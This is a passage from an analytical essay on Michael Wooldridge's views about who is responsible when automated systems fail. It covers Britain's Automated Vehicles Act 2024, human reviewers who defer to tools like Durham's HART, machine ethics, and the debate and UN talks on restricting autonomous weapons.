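Wooldridge fears that organisations will avoid responsibility by blaming the machine. In Tempe, most of the blame fell on an employee, without anyone having to call the car a moral agent. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. Refusing to treat machines as moral agents therefore keeps organisations from blaming the machine, but they can still shift the blame to an employee.

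### What Britain's Automated Vehicles Act changes

Britain has legislated for something close to Wooldridge's rule. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in an authorised automated vehicle and in a position to control it while its self-driving feature is driving. Under section 47, that person generally commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. Among other limits, the protection ends if the car signals the person to take over and they do not do so in the time allowed.

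Responsibility for the driving passes to a company. According to the law firm CMS, in a briefing also titled *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which answers to the government for how the vehicle drives. If the entity breaks a regulatory requirement and road users suffer as a result, ministers can order it to put things right, even when the harm is only "inconvenience" or "annoyance". Insurers compensate injured road users under an Act of 2018.

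The government names the responsible company before the car goes on the road, so nobody has to show after a crash that a particular engineer could have foreseen it. This solves most of the practical problem that Matthias raised. But the Act would not have helped Vasquez, because Uber's car needed constant supervision and so could not have qualified as self-driving. A safety driver in a similar British trial could still face prosecution.

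The Act also does not make the company criminally liable in the way a driver would be. A motorist who kills someone by driving dangerously may go to prison, whereas a self-driving entity mainly faces regulatory penalties. It does commit a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information it should disclose. If an honest company's car kills someone, the family receives compensation and the regulator can demand changes, but probably nobody stands trial. This seems fair if the fleet is much safer than human drivers. It would be too lenient for a company that had skimped on safety, and prosecutors would then have to rely on other laws, such as the one on corporate manslaughter.

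Most of this is not yet in force. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, current to 11 June 2026, marks the immunity as "prospective". The permit scheme for automated passenger services has been in force since 15 May 2026, except for some provisions, including civil penalties for breaking its rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Restrictions on marketing cars as self-driving follow on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

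The government cannot sensibly authorise cars until it decides how safe they must be. Its statement of safety principles was still a draft in September 2026. ITS UK, an industry body, replied to the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). An encyclopedia entry, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, reports that ministers have postponed full operation from 2026 to late 2027. For now, someone who lets a car steer itself on a British road is still legally its driver.

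### The tired custody officer

Many automated systems only make recommendations, which a person, known as the human in the loop, must approve before they take effect. Wooldridge favoured this arrangement in evidence printed in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In the same evidence, he named complacency and the misuse of personal data as the two main risks of AI. He said that if a system appears to make the right decisions, people start to rely on it and assume that it must be better than a human being.

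His example, then and in 2021, was HART, a tool that Durham police trained on several years of custody records to predict whether a suspect would offend again. Wooldridge described it as advising custody officers on whether to release people or keep them in a cell. He had studied it closely and thought it was careful work. Its designers intended it as "another voice in the room", but he feared that officers would gradually stop treating it that way, and that a tired or confused officer with a difficult case would simply do what it recommended. He gave no evidence that this had happened in Durham.

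If he is right, his claim that people remain responsible is harder to defend, because the officer no longer makes the decision that carries the officer's name. Wooldridge's word for this is "abdicate", which implies that the officer is still to blame, like a guard who falls asleep. Sometimes that is fair. But if most officers would defer to the machine at the end of a long shift, their deference is a foreseeable result of how the police force uses the tool, and the people who introduced it share the blame. The same reasoning applies to Uber, which left one person to watch a car that usually drove itself without trouble.

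Even an alert person may not be able to judge a machine's recommendation. Sparrow describes fighter pilots whose computers sort radar signals into friends and enemies. A pilot who fires on the wrong aircraft has made the final decision, but had no time to check the information behind it. Lauwaert and Oimann think most people would hold a drone operator in a similar position less responsible than a soldier with a pistol. The demand for meaningful human control over weapons is partly a response to this problem.

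Lord Blunkett, who is blind, gave the committee a better example of shared control. He said his guide dog uses its initiative, but he would never let it try to cross a road unless he was engaged with it as well. Wooldridge wanted the committee to insist on something similar and "engineer situations where it is not possible to abdicate decisions", but he did not explain how. A police force could start by including plainly wrong recommendations in training exercises and counting how many its officers catch. If they catch hardly any, their approval is a formality, and the force should answer for the tool's decisions as if no officer had reviewed them.

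### Ethics inside the machine

Some researchers think ethics should not be left entirely to the people around the machine. *Machine Ethics* (2019), by Winfield, Michael and colleagues, introduces a field that tries to build ethical values into autonomous systems. They call near-future systems moral agents, because a driverless car or a program that diagnoses disease will have to make choices with ethical consequences. On this view, a machine that acts out of its designers' sight needs a way to recognise that it might hurt someone.

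Part of the disagreement is about words. Winfield and colleagues use a scale devised by the philosopher James Moor. An implicit ethical agent is a machine designed to avoid harmful outcomes. An explicit ethical agent reasons about ethics using rules that its designers wrote or that it learned. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgements, and would need consciousness and free will. Wooldridge means something like a full ethical agent when he talks about moral agents, and Winfield and colleagues agreed in 2019 that none was expected soon. His cautious car, which moves to a safe place when it cannot interpret its situation, counts as an implicit ethical agent, so he accepts the mildest form of machine ethics.

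The main dispute is over machines that reason about right and wrong. Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of such machines, all in laboratories. In one, a robot guarding a prisoner of war had to decide whether to hit back when attacked, using formal logic that specified which actions were forbidden, permitted or obligatory. In another, a program called GenEth learned ethical principles, and its developers asked five ethicists to judge its decisions. The ethicists' agreement with those decisions ranged from 75 to 100 per cent.

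An organisation could disown a principle that such a machine learned more easily than a rule that engineers wrote, because a written rule is evidence of what the engineers chose, and an investigator can ask them to defend it. Wooldridge's imaginary government, for example, insists that it trained its drone properly. Winfield and colleagues want a panel that includes ethicists and lawyers to examine the rules or training cases, and a log of every ethical decision the machine makes. They are also unsure that anyone should build explicit ethical agents, and one risk they cite is that people's own moral agency will weaken. Their position is therefore closer to Wooldridge's than their talk of moral agents suggests.

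David Leslie admitted that he had "skirted" Baroness Shackleton's question by discussing the designers' conflicts of values instead of the machine's morals. He later proposed that the people who design and deploy a system should be accountable for their part at every stage, and should document and justify what they did. Wooldridge praised Leslie's list of principles and also warned against abdicating responsibility to machines.

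Wooldridge's rule leaves open how to divide responsibility among "the organisations that write and deploy" a driverless car, which may include a sensor supplier, a software firm, a carmaker and a taxi operator. The records Leslie demands would help. Lauwaert and Oimann recall the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship's design made matters worse. Several people were to blame, and it was hard to work out how much each had contributed. Britain's Act would name one company to answer for a car, but without good records neither that company nor a court could establish who had made the fatal decision.

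## Whether autonomous weapons should be restricted

On 10 October 2017, Wooldridge gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, alongside the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Wendy Hall. According to the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, he proposed autonomous weapons as a subject for international cooperation. He had in mind "flying landmines" rather than a machine that recognises a particular man and decides that he deserves to die. Each would be made from a £20 drone, a lump of explosive, a camera and a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. The software would only have to recognise a human being and fly the drone into them. He said a smart master's student could already build one.

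Wooldridge thought that countries had dealt with landmines "to a certain extent" and could do something similar with autonomous weapons. He also wanted people to consider how they felt about British companies making autonomous drones and selling them on the open market. He said there was a debate to be had but did not propose a particular rule.

Here Wooldridge supports international action but does not call for a ban, and the reviews of his 2020 book do not report him calling for one. Bodmer asks how international law should control such weapons but does not report Wooldridge's answer.

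According to IJCAI's *Conference Committee*, Wooldridge chaired the 2015 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. On 28 July, researchers there launched the best-known appeal for a ban, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). Its signatories warned of an arms race that would make autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for any army to mass-produce and sure to reach terrorists and dictators. They called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

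Chairing the conference does not show that Wooldridge agreed with the letter. A copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists fourteen notable signatories, including Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis and Francesca Rossi, who was then president of the conference's trustees. Wooldridge is not among them, but more than 20,000 people had signed by then, so this does not show whether he signed. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) went further and promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using such weapons.

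### Restricting a weapon without restricting mathematics

Bodmer reports another argument from the book that seems to count against restrictions. Wooldridge holds that nobody can legislate to limit the general use of AI, any more than the use of mathematics. A trained system performs a very large number of multiplications and additions. A law against "AI" would have to specify which calculations people may not do, and much the same calculations can sort holiday photographs or guide a drone towards a person.

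Asked about regulation in 2017, he had similarly told the peers "AI law, I think no", but he was willing to look at particular areas such as healthcare and data protection. A rule about weapons fits this approach because it would restrict what people build and do, whatever calculations they use. The signatories of the open letter drew a comparison with chemists, who supported a ban on chemical weapons without expecting anyone to ban chemistry. Wooldridge can therefore reject a general AI law and favour a weapons treaty without contradicting himself.

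His comparison is less convincing as an objection to all general laws. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies across many industries, but it mostly sets duties for risky uses and for the companies that sell the systems, and does not forbid any mathematics. It also excludes military uses, so a country that wants rules for autonomous weapons has to make them separately, as Wooldridge's approach would suggest.

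### The case for restriction

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and require commanders to weigh expected civilian deaths against the military advantage. Supporters of restriction doubt that software can apply these rules. A camera may pick out a tank, but a farmer who carries a rifle to guard his animals may look just like a fighter, and a wounded soldier is no longer a lawful target even though he wears the same uniform. Trained systems are also brittle, which adds to this doubt.

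Wooldridge's flying landmine raises a different problem, since it isn't designed to tell soldiers from civilians. Sending one into a city would already be a crime. A new rule would add something only if it applied earlier, when a company makes or sells the drone, which is the stage he asked the peers to think about.

Supporters of restrictions also argue that nobody will answer for the deaths these weapons cause. The 2018 pledge objects to machines taking lives when other people, or nobody, will be to blame. Sparrow argues that this responsibility gap makes the weapons wrong to use. Wooldridge shares only part of this worry, and he thinks it calls for rules that stop governments from denying responsibility for the weapons they deploy.

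The argument that autonomous weapons would make mass killing cheap is closest to what Wooldridge said in 2017. A remote-controlled drone needs a pilot for each attack, so the number of willing pilots limits the number of attacks. Autonomous drones remove that limit. A £20 toy drone could not lift much explosive, but the small attack drones that both sides use in Ukraine cost a few hundred pounds each. Ten thousand of them would cost a few million pounds, less than one modern tank, and a small group could launch them all if no one had to steer them.

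Autonomous weapons might also make wars more likely. An article in Communications of the ACM predicts that some nations will be more willing to start a war if they think they can win without losing troops. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2016) replies in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* that remote-controlled weapons already keep a country's own soldiers out of danger. This is a fair reply, but it does not answer the argument about numbers, because remote control still requires a pilot.

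Some campaigners would object even to a weapon that made no mistakes. Peter Asaro, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, says his solution is "Ban them" in Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020). One of his concerns, in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*, is human dignity. On this view, a decision to kill should come from someone who can understand what a life is worth, and a machine only matches a pattern. But an artillery crew may never see the people it kills, and a landmine involves no decision about its victim. Anyone making this argument therefore needs to explain why selection by a machine is worse, or accept that such artillery fire and landmines are wrong too. The argument is strongest against weapons that hunt people and very weak against a gun that shoots down missiles.

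Wooldridge did not use the dignity argument with the peers. He later claimed that machines do not understand right and wrong, which would fit that argument, but he used the claim to draw a conclusion about who is responsible, not about what the victim is owed.

### The case against a ban

The roboticist Ronald Arkin (2017), in *A roboticist's perspective on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, argues, to the contrary, that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge. A machine has none of these motives and need not protect itself, so an army could program it to hold fire until it was nearly certain of its target, even at the risk of being destroyed. A US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006 gives some support to Arkin's low opinion of human conduct, as about one in ten admitted to hitting civilians or damaging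 their property when there was no need.

Like the argument for driverless cars, this one compares machines with imperfect people. But Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers in ordinary traffic. No army has a comparable record for autonomous weapons, and it would be hard to collect one because battles differ from each other much more than taxi journeys do, armies keep their data secret, and the enemy changes its behaviour once it learns what the software looks for. Arkin may be right about what is possible, but nobody could show it before the weapons were in use.

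Obedience can also be a fault. During the My Lai massacre of 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American troops and the villagers they were killing. A machine that never panics would also carry out a massacre if ordered to, unless its makers had built in a restriction that its owner could not remove. Arkin has in mind an army that wants to obey the law, but the buyer of a flying landmine may want to kill civilians, and more reliable software would help the buyer do so.

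According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin opposes a total ban on autonomous weapons but would judge them one by one. Wadham College's *'No' to ban on killer robots* (2020) reports that the Oxford philosopher Tom Simpson also wants governments to regulate such weapons rather than ban them. Müller goes further and argues that the weapons would probably reduce suffering in war and make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. The claim about accountability is plausible if the weapon records what its sensors detected and who launched it, and if the army is willing to hand over those records.

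People who want a ban and people who want regulation disagree less than their slogans make it seem. The ban proposed in the 2015 letter would not cover defensive weapons. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. It would also limit where and when armies may use other autonomous weapons, and against what targets. These rules would outlaw Wooldridge's flying landmine but still allow a ship's missile-defence gun. Someone who wants regulation could accept that result, and so could many who say they want a ban.

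The difficulty of verifying compliance is a harder objection to answer. An inspector can recognise a landmine or test a factory for nerve agent, but a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which the owner can change in minutes after the inspector has left. Wooldridge's comparison with mathematics explains why even a narrow rule about weapons is hard to enforce, as does his example of the master's student, who doesn't need a factory.

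Countries have agreed to bans they could not verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. But most other members appear to have complied, and no company openly sells germ weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have similarly mixed results. It would not stop a determined government or a clever student, but it could stop firms from advertising flying landmines and selling them by the thousand, since a firm that wants customers cannot keep its product secret.

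### What counts as autonomous

A country can also avoid a rule by defining autonomous weapons so narrowly that its own don't count. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in Issues in Science and Technology, uses the usual definition, which is weapons that can attack without further human intervention. Russell told a House of Lords committee in 2023, according to a UK Parliament transcript, that Britain seemed to mean something much narrower. Its definition required a machine "capable of accepting higher-level intent", roughly one that understands what its commander is trying to achieve. Britain called a weapon that followed identifiable rules "automated" rather than autonomous.

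Russell thought the British definition explained the 2016 reply from Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, to AI researchers asking for a ban. Fallon wrote that fully autonomous systems did not exist and probably would not for many years, if ever. A year later Wooldridge told the Lords that a student could build one. Both could be right, because the British definition required a grasp of people's intentions and so would have left out the flying landmine, the weapon Wooldridge thought countries should discuss.

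Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on the definition, as three existing kinds of weapon show. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that many warships carry against incoming missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it finds, tracks and fires at targets by itself, because a person would be too slow. It is autonomous under Russell's definition and automated under the British one. Russell treats missile defence as autonomous but not lethal, since it fires at objects, though such weapons can still endanger people. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. The aircraft's crew ejected and survived.

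A loitering munition circles over an area until a target appears, then dives onto it. Some versions wait for an operator's approval, but Israel's Harpy can attack enemy radars without it by homing in on their signals. The Harpy is autonomous under the common definition, because nobody picks the particular radar, but automated under the British one, because it follows an identifiable rule. Its operator chooses the area and the type of signal but cannot know, hours later, whether the radar is beside a hospital.

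The hardest case is a drone that finishes its attack after losing its radio link. This has become common in Ukraine because both sides jam each other's signals. If the pilot picks a vehicle and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it, a person has selected the target, as with many older guided missiles. If the software loses that vehicle behind some trees and attacks a similar one, the software has selected the target. The same drone can be remote-controlled when it takes off and autonomous when it strikes, and its wreckage may not show whether a person or the software selected the target.

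Many campaigners prefer to ask whether a weapon is under meaningful human control, which requires that people understand and influence its use of force enough to answer for it. This question gives better answers than a label does. A Phalanx crew on the open sea knows roughly what the gun will fire at and can switch it off. The Harpy's operator has less control the longer the weapon flies and the more civilians live below it. The jammed drone is under control if it may attack only the vehicle the pilot chose and must otherwise abandon the attack.

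The phrase is still vague. A commander who presses "approve" every few seconds has some control, but after a long shift it may be no more meaningful than the tired custody officer's. To prevent people from giving up their judgment in this way, a treaty would have to set measurable limits, such as how long a weapon may search and how large an area it may cover.

### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 its members agreed to develop rules within two years, but did not decide whether they would be legally binding. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while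 the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A diplomat from a country that wanted them said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes the same night as a collapse. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, but the plan failed shortly before five in the morning, after Russia objected. All 128 parties to the convention must agree to any decision, so a single country can block it. The same rule will apply to the new talks.

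Governments could get round this by following the landmine precedent that Wooldridge mentioned. In 1996 the same convention produced rules on mines that many governments thought too weak. Canada invited willing countries to negotiate outside it, and they signed a ban on anti-personnel mines the following year. More than 160 countries joined, including Britain. The United States, Russia and China did not, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would be quicker to write, but it would probably lack the countries with the most advanced weapons, and its members might leave when they felt threatened.

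Britain has not wanted a binding treaty of either kind. In 2018 UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations, listed it with France, Israel, Russia and the United States among the powerful opponents of a ban. In 2023 the Lords committee that heard from Russell urged the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined the following year and maintained existing law was enough. It said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, which is hard to check without a definition. Ministers could still act on the question Wooldridge raised in 2017 without waiting for an agreement in Geneva, since British companies already need a licence to export weapons.
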